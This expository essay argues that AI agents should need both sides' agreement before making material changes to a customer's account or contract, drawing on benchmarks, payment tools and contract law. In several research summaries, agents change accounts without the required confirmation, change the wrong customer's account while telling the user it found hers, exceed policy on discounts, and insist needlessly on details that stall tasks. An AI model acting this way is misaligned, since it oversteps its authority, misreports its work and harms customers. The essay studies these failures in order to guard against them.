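# Requiring Both Sides' Agreement When an AI Agent Changes a Client's Account or Contract

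## What bilateral consent is, with one example

Bilateral consent is a rule for AI agents that can change a customer's account or contract. An important change takes effect only after both the party the agent acts for and the party on the other side of the account have agreed to it. An AI agent here is a system that takes actions through software tools rather than only producing text. It can look up a bill, issue a refund, update a payment card or switch a plan. Such agents are already on sale. The vendor Decagon advertises agents for telecoms companies that process plan changes and make offers to customers who are about to cancel. Virgin Media O2, a British broadband and mobile company, was trialling a voice agent on its support line in September 2026, though it handles only routine faults, according to Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls*.

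Suppose a broadband company's support agent offers a 24-month plan at $52 a month, with a $200 fee for leaving early, to a client who pays $60 a month on a month-to-month plan. If the old price would have stayed at $60, the client would save $192 over the two years, paying $1,248 instead of $1,440. But the fee is larger than the whole saving, so a client who leaves at any point before the end would have done better on the old plan. For example, a client who leaves after six months has saved $48 and owes $200.

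Whether this is a good offer depends on how likely the client is to leave, which the company can only guess. If the only possibilities were staying the full term and leaving at month 12, the client would gain $192 by staying and lose $104 by leaving, and would break even at about a 65% chance of leaving. Many people would accept the offer, but a tenant whose lease runs out next summer probably shouldn't.

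The company here is the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The client is the affected party, the other side, whose rights, money, data or duties the change alters. ("Client" always means the customer whose account is at issue, and the client is sometimes the principal.) The switch is a material change, one important enough that a reasonable party would want to decide on it before it takes effect. Fixing a typo in the client's street name is presumably not a material change.

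Bilateral consent means that the company and the client both agree to the same change before it takes effect. Suppose a manager approves switching a client's plan to "$52 for 24 months, $200 to leave early", and the client, who has heard only "$52 a month", types yes. This is not bilateral consent, because they have approved different terms. To avoid this, both sides need to answer the same change proposal, a fixed record of exactly what would change. If the agent switches the plan at noon and the client's yes arrives at three, the switch was also made without bilateral consent, even if everyone is happy with the result.

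The company's consent is easy to overlook because the agent is its own, but an agent can offer things its company never agreed to. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions an airline chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The support agent's offer of the $52 plan therefore doesn't establish that the company agrees to it. Someone with the power to commit the company must approve the offer, or the company must have given standing consent, which is agreement in advance to any change within stated limits.

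"Agent" and "principal" are legal terms whose meanings changed when computing adopted them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a definition of legal agency as one person's power to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. Unlike software, a human agent agrees to take on the role and can be sued for overstepping it. More important for consent, Riedl and Desai point out that agency law involves a principal, an agent and a third party, while the standard computer science model includes only the agent and whoever sets its objective. That model therefore leaves out the affected party, who is roughly the law's third party.

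Some AI developers use "principal" more broadly. Anthropic, in its document on how its Claude models should behave, counts users among the principals, so a client chatting with a support agent built on Claude would be one. That is reasonable for describing whom the model should help, but the narrower legal sense works better for consent because it distinguishes the side that sent the agent from the side that didn't.

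### Three arrangements

Who counts as principal and who as affected party depends on whose agent is acting.

| Who has an agent | Principal | Affected party | In the broadband case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | The client | The support agent offers the client the 24-month plan |
| The client | The client | The company | The client's assistant logs in and asks for the 24-month plan, perhaps without the fee |
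| Both | Each side, for its own agent | Each side, for the other's agent | The assistant and the support agent settle the terms between them |

Customer-service benchmarks test the company's own agent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had one language model play a customer while another worked as the agent of an online shop or an airline. The shop's written policy requires the agent to list the details of any cancellation, modification, return or exchange and get an explicit yes from the customer before going ahead. The policy also sets limits on what the company will agree to. For instance, the agent may cancel an order only while it is pending, and may refund a return only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The company agrees only in this general way, so the customer is the only one who approves the specific change.

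When the client runs the agent, the question is whether the company has agreed. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue for a qualified right to let an automated proxy use privileges that the account holder already has, within a set scope and until the account holder revokes it. (In August 2026, a US appeals court took a related view, concluding that the user, and not the AI company Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, as *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports.) The limit on scope helps show what the company has agreed to. If the contract lets the client cancel a monthly plan, the company agreed to that when it made the contract, and it makes little difference whether a person or a program cancels it. But the client has no privilege to waive the $200 fee, and so cannot delegate one to an agent, which means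 somebody at the company has to agree to the waiver.

The client's agreement still matters, because an agent can cause trouble for its principal as well as for the other side. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. An assistant told to cut household bills might well accept the 24-month plan, which lowers the bill, and leave the client to discover the fee when they move out.

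With an agent on each side, the two programs could settle on the $52 plan in seconds without anyone reading it. Whether that counts as bilateral consent depends on what each principal authorised. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* explains that under European law an AI agent has no will of its own, and its acceptance binds the principal only within the authority the principal granted or appeared to grant. A client who authorised "anything under $55 a month" has agreed to a price and arguably to nothing else. A secure connection between the agents doesn't extend that consent. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for handling consent between agents, makes this point about Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents find and authenticate one another. Authentication establishes whether one agent may call another's function, but not whether the calling agent may keep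 the output, pass it on, or spend above some threshold without telling its principal.

Agreement from two parties may also not be enough. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of whose consent should govern effects on people who never dealt with the agent. A flatmate who works from home has a stake in the broadband connection but no contract with the company, so bilateral consent, taken literally, would not require the flatmate's agreement.

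### Two approvals on the same side

A business that takes payments through Stripe can turn on a control with a confusingly similar name, documented in Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*. An administrator of the business writes a rule for a sensitive action, such as creating a refund, changing a bank account, or creating or cancelling a subscription. The rule can have conditions. For example, it can apply only to refunds above a certain amount, only when requests come too fast, or only to actions by AI agents, which Stripe recognises by a tag on their API keys (the credentials that software uses to connect).

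When an action triggers the rule, Stripe interrupts it and creates an approval request. A reviewer the administrator has picked from the team approves or denies the request, and nobody may approve their own. The action completes automatically once approved. Nothing changes if the request is denied, and it expires if nobody approves it within 14 days. Some of these rules apply to agents by default and cover refunds, subscription cancellations, payouts, currency conversions, and outbound payments and transfers. When an agent attempts one of these actions, it gets an error and Stripe submits the request for review.

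In the broadband example, if the support agent cancels the $60 subscription and creates a new one at $52, Stripe's default rule requires approval for the cancellation, and an administrator could add a rule for the new subscription. Editing the existing subscription instead might not trigger a request, because that is not on Stripe's list of supported actions. When there is a request, a supervisor opens it, reads the reason and taps Approve, without anyone asking the client. The reason may name the customer, as in Stripe's sample "Customer support request for Jenny Rosen", but the customer has no other part in the process.

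Internal dual approval is approval by two people on the same side, such as two employees. The bank bunq offers a version for business accounts, and its *How do I enable Four-Eye Approval?* describes the second approver as another member of the same company. For businesses with only one team member, Stripe treats the agent's key as an actor independent of the administrator, so that one person can review the actions their own agent proposes. These are sensible protections against a dishonest employee or an agent's mistakes. A supervisor's approval could well serve as the company's half of bilateral consent, but no number of employee approvals can supply the client's half.

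### Logging in, general permission and notice

A login identifies the client but doesn't show that they agree to a particular change. The shop agent in Yao and colleagues' benchmark identifies customers by email address, or by name and zip code, and must still get a yes before each change. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules, encodes a later version of that shop policy. It separately requires that the customer has authenticated, owns the order, and has confirmed the change. A broadband client who logs in to ask why the router is blinking has met the equivalent of the first two requirements but hasn't agreed to any change. The same is true if the client's agent logs in. According to Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, proof that a linked account acted is not proof that the person behind it intended that specific transaction.

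General permission to use an agent is a harder case because the client has agreed to something. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), imagines an agent that follows the user's instructions fully but books a connecting flight with only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could dispute the purchase as unauthorised, arguing that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Goodwin asks whether a payment provider should assume authorisation once the most material conditions are satisfied, or should make the user review and consent to the terms. Under bilateral consent, the client must agree to the terms of any material change. "Find me cheaper broadband" permits the agent to search and bring back an offer, but the client must still agree to the 24-month term and the $200 fee, either when the offer arrives or in a standing consent that covers them.

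Telling a client about a change afterward, as in an email that reads "Your new plan is active", is not bilateral consent. Under the grading instructions in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, a summary given to the caller after the fact does not satisfy a requirement to get the caller's confirmation first. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint that appears after a payment or a change to a record "records consent too late".

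Telling the client only after a change is tempting because the result often looks fine. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, ran the airline tasks from the same benchmark with simulated customers who, when the agent first asked them to confirm, told it to "just do it and stop asking". A standard agent made changes without the required yes in 13 of 50 tasks with OpenAI's gpt-4.1, and in 29 of 128 runs with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. With cooperative customers, the Haiku agent made none. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full marks, because the database ended up in the expected state. The experiment covered one domain with simulated customers, and it tested only the customer's agreement, because the policy fixed the company's side throughout. Still, it is decent evidence that a correct-looking account doesn't show whether the client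 agreed to the change.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in regulated customer service, including telecoms, and grades the outcome and the process separately. In its default set-up, the agent can only prepare a draft. The customer confirms the draft, and the surrounding software then submits it only if the fields still match what the customer confirmed.

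## Why one side's approval may not be enough

There are three main reasons to ask the other side before an agent changes an account. Each side knows facts that the other lacks. The principal may gain from a change that harms the affected party. And the party who gives permission is often not the one who needs a remedy when the change turns out to be wrong.

### Facts that only one side has

In one banking task in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, a customer gets $60 from a cash machine and then finds a debit of $100. The bank can look up the debit, but the customer counted the notes. The customer probably doesn't know that the bank wants written confirmation of the complaint, sent to a particular address. The agent can't see the customer's private facts directly, and the simulated customer confirms a draft only if the fields under review match those facts.

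This kind of confirmation catches only what the customer is able to check. Across seven models and 840 runs, 582 runs reached the right result, but only 116 of them also followed the required process. The software submitted no draft without the customer's confirmation, and the other 466 runs still broke a rule, such as the one about telling the customer where to send the written confirmation. Customers can't notice the absence of a notice they have never heard of. (An AI judge made many of these assessments. It agreed with an expert on 88% of the 120 conversations that the researchers used to refine it.)

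With the broadband offer, too, neither side can safely approve on the other's behalf. The client knows that the lease runs out next summer, and the company knows whether its network can deliver the plan at the client's address.

### How many errors two approvals catch

Suppose, as an invented example, that agents propose 200 wrong changes, and that the principal misses 40% of them and the client misses 30%. If only the principal must approve, 80 wrong changes take effect. If the client must also approve, and the two sides miss errors independently, the client misses 30% of those 80, so 24 take effect.

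Independence here means that an error the principal missed is no harder for the client to spot than any other error. This is a strong assumption. If both sides read the same summary, written by the agent, and it leaves out the $200 fee, the client will tend to miss the error for the same reason the principal did. In the worst case, all 60 errors that the client misses are among the 80 that the principal missed, so 60 take effect, the same number as if only the client's approval had been required.

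More generally, if *c* is the share of the principal's misses that the client also misses, then

wrong changes that take effect = 200 × 40% × *c*.

*c* is 30% under independence and 75% in the worst case. It can fall below 30% if the client is especially good at spotting errors the company can't see, such as a wrong moving date.

| Who approves | What they rely on | Wrong changes that take effect |
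|---|---|---|
| Principal only | Any source | 80 |
| Principal and client | Separate information, independent misses | 24 |
| Principal and client | The same misleading summary | Up to 60 |
| Three company reviewers, each missing 40% | Separate information, independent misses | About 13 |
| Three company reviewers, each missing 40% | The same misleading summary | Up to 80 |

The approvers' independence therefore matters more than their number. Three supervisors who share a misleading summary may do no better than one, while a supervisor and a client with separate information cut the errors by more than two thirds.

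*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for AI agents. Suppose one customer matches a name in one shop and two match it in another, but every lookup the agent may run returns the same results in both. The agent chooses each step from what it has seen so far, so until it asks somebody a question, it must go ahead equally often in both shops. Adding a check that uses only the same transcript, such as an extra instruction or a second program that vets the action, doesn't help. It holds the agent back equally in both shops, so it stops right changes as readily as wrong ones.

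The researchers also tested this with an instruction to act only within what the user's words authorise. For most agents, the instruction cut the rate of acting when only one record matched by more than 20 percentage points. But when the search returned only the first match, each agent's rate of acting under the instruction differed by at most 9 points between cases with one matching record and cases with two. A supervisor who sees only what the agent saw could presumably reject more actions, but could not tell any better whether a second record matched.

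Shi and DiFranzo note that a checker can share the model, context, retrieved evidence and objective of the agent it checks. A human reviewer doesn't share the model but may still receive a compressed summary that the agent wrote. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* adds that a supervisor may see only the final output when the trouble occurred earlier, in a tool call or a delegated subtask. Likewise, a client who reads only the agent's summary knows their own plans but has no better view than the supervisor of what the agent is about to do.

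### Two customers with the same name

Zhao and colleagues also measured how often agents change the wrong customer's account. They used the online shop from Yao and colleagues' benchmark, where the lookup by name and zip code returns only the first match. No two of the shop's 500 customers share both a name and a zip code, so for each of 87 tasks the researchers added a second customer with the requester's. Thirteen agents attempted every task, with another language model playing the requester.

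When the lookup returned the other customer first, agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in 262 of 1,131 conversations, or 23%. In 211 of these, the agent did not question whether it had the right account before acting. One agent told a customer called Yara that it had found her account, then cancelled an order belonging to a different Yara.

A lookup that returned every match cut the number from 262 to 86 with the customers stored in the same order. Only 19 of the 86 came without any earlier question about the account. But agents often read both profiles to tell the customers apart, and in 39% of conversations, averaged over both storage orders, they disclosed some of the other customer's data. A third version asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. When the customer knew their street and gave it truthfully, this made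 wrong-account changes impossible by design, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer to find.

Newer models also failed when the lookup hid the second customer. Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40. Neither model changed the wrong account when the lookup was complete, but Claude Opus 5.5 finished only 2 of the 40 tasks and GPT-6.1 sol only 9, mostly because they insisted on an email address that the simulated customer didn't have.

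Asking the customer did not reliably prevent changes to the wrong account. Of the 86 such changes under the complete lookup, 67 came after the agent had questioned the account, and in 64 of those the customer's answer seemed to settle the matter. The customer gave a detail of the wrong account in 28 cases and confirmed the agent's choice in 36. The simulated customers had no email address of their own to offer and often picked one that the agent had listed. Real people would usually recognise their own address, so these figures probably overstate the problem.

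Still, nobody asked the affected party, who was the other Yara and not the one in the chat. A supervisor looking at the same profile would have had little reason to object, and the Yara in the chat wanted an order cancelled. A request sent to the contact details on the account would have reached the one person with a reason to refuse.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often such collisions happen. The experiment can't show that, because the researchers created the collisions themselves, but they probably don't happen often. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found four that clearly return only the first match when searching by a value that several records can share.

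### How often agents break the rules on confirmation

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models for ordinary rule-breaking on the 164 airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark. Three larger models labelled each run by majority vote and found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs with GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The labels matched human annotators' labels on 27 of 30 sampled runs.

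These counts include every kind of violation, such as cancelling an ineligible order or giving the customer unsupported information, and Hua and colleagues don't break them down by rule. A second test provides a rough estimate of the share that involved missing confirmation. In that test, they gave the agents a tool for recording the customer's approval of the exact action. Checks that read this record caught 136 of the 274 violating runs, about half. The estimate is rough because a run can break several rules at once.

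Stronger models do much better. The larger GLM-5.2 broke a rule in 8 of 60 runs, but this was on a different benchmark, of office tasks, where the labels were less reliable. Human annotators found violations in 5 of 30 sampled runs, and the three models had flagged only one of those five. *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*, from Princeton's HAL, scored 13 agents on the original airline tasks for compliance with a set of constraints. The least accurate agent scored 0.59 for compliance and the most accurate scored 0.95. Sikaroudi found no unconfirmed changes by Claude Opus 5.5 in 20 airline tasks with cooperative customers. This result is encouraging but limited, because the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also made none until customers pushed back.

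So the case for a second approval can't rest on the violation rates of small models. As agents improve, the 200 wrong changes in the invented example may fall to 20, and the client will catch a tenth as many errors while reviewing nearly as many requests. This weakens the case for using a second approval to catch errors in routine changes. But better agents don't solve the problem of a lookup that hides a customer, or of a change that is exactly what the principal wanted.

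### Changes that pay the principal

A client who takes the 24-month broadband plan and leaves after 12 months pays the company $104 more than on the old plan. A careful, honest manager could read the whole offer and approve it. Nothing is wrong from the company's side, so this isn't a miss in the sense used in the calculation above. Adding a second and third manager wouldn't help, since they work for the same company.

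An agent can harm clients without anyone intending it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports a workshop of 30 experts held in March 2026, gives the hypothetical example of a financial agent built to maximise efficiency. Its criteria might favour profitability or lower liability over equal treatment, so that it treats wealthy and poor customers differently without being told to. Shi and DiFranzo argue more broadly that the operator keeps the efficiency gains from an unsupervised agent, while users and affected parties bear the burden of proving its errors. Both arguments about incentives are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement of how often this happens.

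A client may also approve changes that harm the company. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes grading rules for customer-service agents that flag a refund larger than the customer paid, a discount of the wrong value, and an exception granted because the customer made an emotional appeal. A client would happily approve all of these, so if the client's approval were enough, the company would have no protection against its own agent giving away too much, or against a client's agent that is good at asking for fee waivers.

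A client's consent gives limited protection here, because the client can agree to a bad deal. Someone who doesn't notice the $200 fee, or who overestimates their chance of staying for two years, will say yes and lose money. But asking the client at least gives the decision to someone who would rather not pay the $104.

### Who needs the remedy

When a change goes wrong, the principal often doesn't bear the damage. Shi and DiFranzo studied how 63 public documents about agents deal with this, coding what each one clearly showed. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Thirty of the documents clearly showed effects on third parties. Only one clearly showed a way to challenge an action, and it was a general paper on contestable AI that didn't describe an agent. Six clearly placed a checkpoint before a consequential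 action, and two clearly described how to undo or repair one.

One person did the coding, and the sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail. The counts also cover only what the documents mention, and a company may have a good complaints desk that its engineers never wrote about. A paper on how well an agent books flights has little reason to describe one. The study is therefore weak evidence about what companies do, but it suggests that people who write about agents notice the effects on others much more often than they explain what those affected can do about them.

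In the case of the two Yaras, the one whose order the agent cancelled wasn't in the conversation, has no transcript, and may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving affected people an identifier for the action, the name of whoever is responsible, and a way to get a correction without access to the agent's console. These would help her only after she noticed the missing order.

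Even the party that bought the agent may struggle to recover its losses. Hua and colleagues note that the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, and that a claim may depend on logs held by the provider. They propose an insurance scheme in which the provider deposits money in advance and loses some of it if the agent's records show that it broke a stated promise. But only a party to the session who is registered as its claimant can file a claim, so the other Yara would get nothing.

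A client's chance to refuse a change beforehand is worth more when remedies are slow, capped or out of reach. A company that corrects mistakes within a day, without argument and at its own expense, has less need to ask first.

### Objections

**The affected party may know less than the agent.** People are often wrong about their own accounts. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a user asks the agent to deactivate someone's account and says the person isn't assigned to any project, but the record shows one. The user's approval means little here, and the agent should rely on the record. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent look up a fact when it can do so without changing anything, and ask the user when it can't.

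This objection is a good reason not to require both sides' agreement for changes that the records settle and that cost the affected party nothing, such as removing a duplicate charge or correcting a tax code on an invoice. The client has no useful information about either. The objection fails for the 24-month plan. The company knows far more about its plans, but the client knows when they are moving and will pay the fee if they leave early. If the client doesn't know about the fee, that is a reason to explain it, perhaps better than most companies do.

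**The affected party may refuse out of self-interest.** A client whose six-month discount has run out would prefer to keep it, and could do so forever if returning to full price required their consent. Few people would agree to a late fee. A company could refuse a cancellation just to keep collecting $60 a month. And if someone has taken over a client's account, a request for the client's consent to freeze it may go to the thief instead.

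So requiring fresh consent makes little sense for changes that carry out terms both sides have already accepted, or for emergency freezes that protect the account holder. It makes more sense for new terms. A client who turns down the 24-month plan until the company drops the fee is also refusing to gain an advantage, but this is ordinary bargaining, and the old plan continues in the meantime. The hard case is a contract that lets the company change any term whenever it likes. If agreeing to that contract counted as accepting every later change, the company would never need fresh consent, so the earlier agreement has to be reasonably specific.

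**The affected party may prefer not to be asked.** In the invented example, the principal stops 120 of the 200 wrong changes and the client receives the remaining 9,880 requests, assuming the principal approves every change that is right. If the client's misses are independent of the principal's, the client catches 56 errors, or one for every 176 requests. At a minute per request, clients spend about three hours for each error caught. If both sides rely on the same misleading summary, it could be more than eight hours. Three hours is worth spending to prevent a $500 mistake, but not a $5 one. Frequent requests also make people approve out of habit, which is why Shi and DiFranzo would reserve them for changes that are consequential, hard to reverse or uncertain, or that affect people other than the one who delegated the task.

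Clients tire of questions, which is reason enough not to require fresh consent for small changes that are easy to undo, or for anything the client has already covered with a standing consent. But being tired of questions doesn't mean a client has agreed to whatever comes next. In one of Sikaroudi's airline runs, an impatient customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and brushed off the request for confirmation. The standard agent made a new booking that the customer had never requested, then modified the original one. The agent that had to wait for a clear yes described the change again, got the yes, and made only that change.

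## What the law already requires

A contract is an agreement, so changing one normally requires another agreement. Lawyers call this requirement mutual assent. It resembles bilateral consent but is easier to satisfy. Courts ask what each side's words and conduct would reasonably appear to mean, and they sometimes hold clients to terms the clients never read. Most of this law predates AI agents, so applying it to them takes some guesswork.

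### Changing a contract or using a right it gives

The Arizona Supreme Court's *Cornell v. Desert Financial Credit Union* (2023) sets out a common US rule for two parties who have exchanged promises. Changing the terms requires a new offer, an acceptance, and consideration, meaning each side gives something in return. The 24-month broadband plan easily meets this requirement because the client gets $8 off each month and the company gets a commitment. A later promise to waive the $200 fee is harder to enforce because the client gives nothing for it. A court might still enforce the waiver if the client relied on it, for instance by moving out early.

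A party can use a right the contract already gives without the other side's new agreement, because doing so doesn't modify the contract. Examples are a client canceling a monthly plan, or a company charging $200 to a client who accepted that fee and then left after six months. A useful test is whether one party could insist on the step if the other objected. The company can insist on the fee, but it can't force a monthly client to move to the 24-month plan.

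The test breaks down when the contract says that the company may change any term, but courts generally don't take such a clause literally.

### Clauses that let one side change the terms

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided *Douglas v. US District Court* in 2007. Joe Douglas had long-distance telephone service from AOL. Talk America took over the business and added extra charges, a class action waiver, an arbitration clause and a choice of New York law to the contract. It posted the new contract on its website and, by Douglas's account, never told him. He paid automatically by credit card, had no reason to visit the site, and kept using the service for four years.

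The court held that the new terms did not bind Douglas because he had no notice of them. A revised contract is only an offer, and nobody can accept an offer without knowing it exists. Continued use might count as assent, but only after proper notice. The court added that, without notice, Douglas would have had to check the website every day and compare every word with his existing contract. A client's AI agent could do this easily, but that probably wouldn't change the result, because the court's main point was that customers have no duty to check.

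The Arizona case, unlike the Douglas opinion, discusses a clause that allowed changes. Eva Cornell opened accounts at a credit union in 2018 under terms that the credit union could change "from time to time". In 2021 the credit union added an arbitration clause, on page five of a 14-page document, and gave customers a deadline for opting out. It announced the change in an orange-and-blue banner on monthly statements. Cornell saw the banner twice but never clicked through to the terms.

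The Arizona Supreme Court held that silence can amount to acceptance in a consumer relationship that either side may end at any time. There are three conditions:

- The original terms told the consumer that the business could change them.
- The consumer received reasonable notice of the change and a chance to opt out while keeping the existing relationship.
- The consumer carried on past a reasonable opt-out period.

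The consumer need not have read the notice. The court was answering a legal question for a federal judge and did not decide whether the banner was good enough. So Cornell may have agreed to arbitration under Arizona law, although she did nothing that would count as bilateral consent.

The court took most of this rule from a draft of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, writes restatements to summarise the law, and they are not binding until a court adopts them. *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts and the "Totality of the Circumstances"* (Weise, 2025) reprints the section on modifications. Under that section, the business bears the burden of proof, and a general warning that terms may change is not enough notice. A contract may set up a procedure that replaces the right to refuse a change with a right to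 leave, but only if leaving involves no unreasonable cost, loss of value or personal burden. The business must also propose the change in good faith, and the change must be fair given unanticipated circumstances and must not undermine a promise that was part of the basis of the original bargain.

Suppose the broadband company emails clients on the 24-month plan to say that the price will be $58 from next month, and that anyone who objects may leave. If leaving still costs $200, clients can hardly leave without unreasonable cost. The increase also undermines the promise of $52 for 24 months, which is presumably why they took the plan. Arizona's rule may not cover this plan, because clients can't end it freely. The same email would be much more likely to bind a client on the monthly plan to the new price.

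Other jurisdictions have different rules. In a 1998 decision that the Ninth Circuit has cited, a California court refused to enforce a new arbitration clause against a bank's existing customers, even though they had received notice by mail. In the EU, the European Electronic Communications Code requires telecoms companies to give at least a month's notice of contract changes. Customers can then leave without further cost unless the change is purely to their benefit, is purely administrative, or follows directly from a change in the law. The protection is therefore mostly a right to leave, and a client who wants to stay may not be able to keep the old terms.

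The Restatement's drafters doubt that asking consumers for consent more often would help. A comment that Weise quotes says procedures for informed consent bring consumers "relatively little value" and may also have costs. The drafters rely more on courts to strike down unfair terms afterwards. This is a good argument against seeking separate agreement to every clause in a 14-page document, but a much weaker one against asking about the $200 fee, which takes one sentence to explain and which the client can weigh against their own plans.

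### Contracts made by software

The main US statute on automated contracts is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text for states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, as enacted in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), the electronic agents of two parties may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A person may also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by doing something they are free to refuse and have reason to know will cause the agent to complete the transaction.

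Under section 14, if the client's assistant and the company's support agent agree on the 24-month plan at three in the morning, neither side can get out of the deal merely because everyone was asleep. But the section doesn't establish that the assistant had authority to accept a two-year commitment, or that the $200 fee became part of the deal. A third rule, in Counsel Stack's *Minnesota § 325L.14* (2000), leaves the contract's terms to the ordinary law that governs it.

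New York has its own statute on electronic signatures. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made through electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The uniform act's drafters mostly had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. In their official comments, they foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce more autonomous programs, and they left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

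Section 10 of the uniform act covers errors. Suppose a client chatting with the support agent means to ask about the 24-month plan but taps "Switch" instead. The client can undo the switch if the agent offered no review screen or other chance to prevent or correct the error. The client must also promptly tell the company, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from the switch. A broadband client who notices after a month at the lower price has arguably benefited already and so may not meet the last condition. The company can't remove this protection by contract, but it can avoid such reversals by showing a review screen.

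This protection covers only an individual's own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. It probably doesn't help a client whose own assistant picks the wrong plan, and it doesn't help a company whose agent quotes the wrong price. Both would have to rely on the general law of mistake or on their contract.

Section 10 has a separate rule for transmission errors when the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting them. If only one side follows the procedure, and the other would have caught the error by following it too, the side that followed it can avoid the result. A company and a business client could therefore give a confirmation procedure some legal weight by agreeing to it in advance.

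### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Agency law binds a principal to what an agent does with actual authority, which the principal has given, or with apparent authority, which the other side reasonably infers from the principal's conduct. Software can't be an agent in this legal sense. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, so a malfunction has the same legal consequences as that of any other tool.

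For a company's own support agent, both approaches usually lead to the same result. If the company told its agent never to discount by more than 10% and the agent offers the $52 plan, which is 13% off, the company is probably still bound. The client can't see the instruction and has good reason to think that an agent on the company's website can quote prices.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known dispute of this kind, a Canadian small claims tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. However, it based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, so the case doesn't establish that a chatbot can change a contract.

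A client who knows that an offer is a mistake is in a weaker position, but when both sides use software, it is hard to say whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a cryptocurrency platform. The platform reversed the trades on its own initiative, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this breached the contract. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software knew. That approach may not suit a language model because, unlike those programs, it does not follow fixed rules, and its developers do not know what it will offer a particular client.

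The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) in 2024, lets the parties agree on how to attribute the actions of automated systems between them. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected it. Under these rules the company would probably be held to the $52 plan, but not to an offer of free broadband for life. Like the Restatement, a model law has no legal force of its own, and countries must enact it first.

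When a client's assistant goes too far, the answer depends on whom the client is arguing with. Goodwin describes the US position on payments:

- **Bank account.** If a consumer gives an agent their credentials, the law presumes that its transfers are authorised, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended.
- **Credit card.** Apparent authority is enough to make a payment authorised. But the consumer can also dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss.
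- **Wire transfer or commercial payment order.** If the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

These rules settle most disputes with the bank. No statute settles a dispute between the client and the assistant's provider, so its outcome depends on what the client asked for, how the agent interpreted the request, and what records exist.

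European law is more favorable to the user, who is generally not bound by what the agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. According to Tech Policy Press, the user may also have a claim against the tool's provider. EU digital identity wallets could make the limits of the agent's authority easier to check, because they can carry a statement that a merchant can verify, such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y".

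A client whose assistant clicked past the $200 fee may also have a stronger argument against it than a client who clicked past it personally. Courts usually reject complaints about unread online terms because the user had a chance to read them. Mondaq suggests that this reasoning is weaker when the user was never on the page, although courts will remain reluctant to reject standard terms wholesale. It predicts that judges will apply existing doctrine to AI agents rather than create special law for them.

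### Switching a customer's telephone company

In some sectors, rules beyond general contract law require the client to confirm the specific change. One US example is telephone service, where switching a customer's company without permission is called "slamming". The Federal Communications Commission processed 8,761 slamming complaints in 1995 and 20,475 in 1997, according to its *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2025).

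Under the federal rules, which eCFR publishes, a carrier may not submit a switch until it has the subscriber's authorisation and has verified it. It can do so in one of four ways:

- a signed letter, on a separate document or screen that contains no inducements
- an automated call from the telephone number in question
- confirmation by an independent third party
- for services within a state, a procedure set by that state

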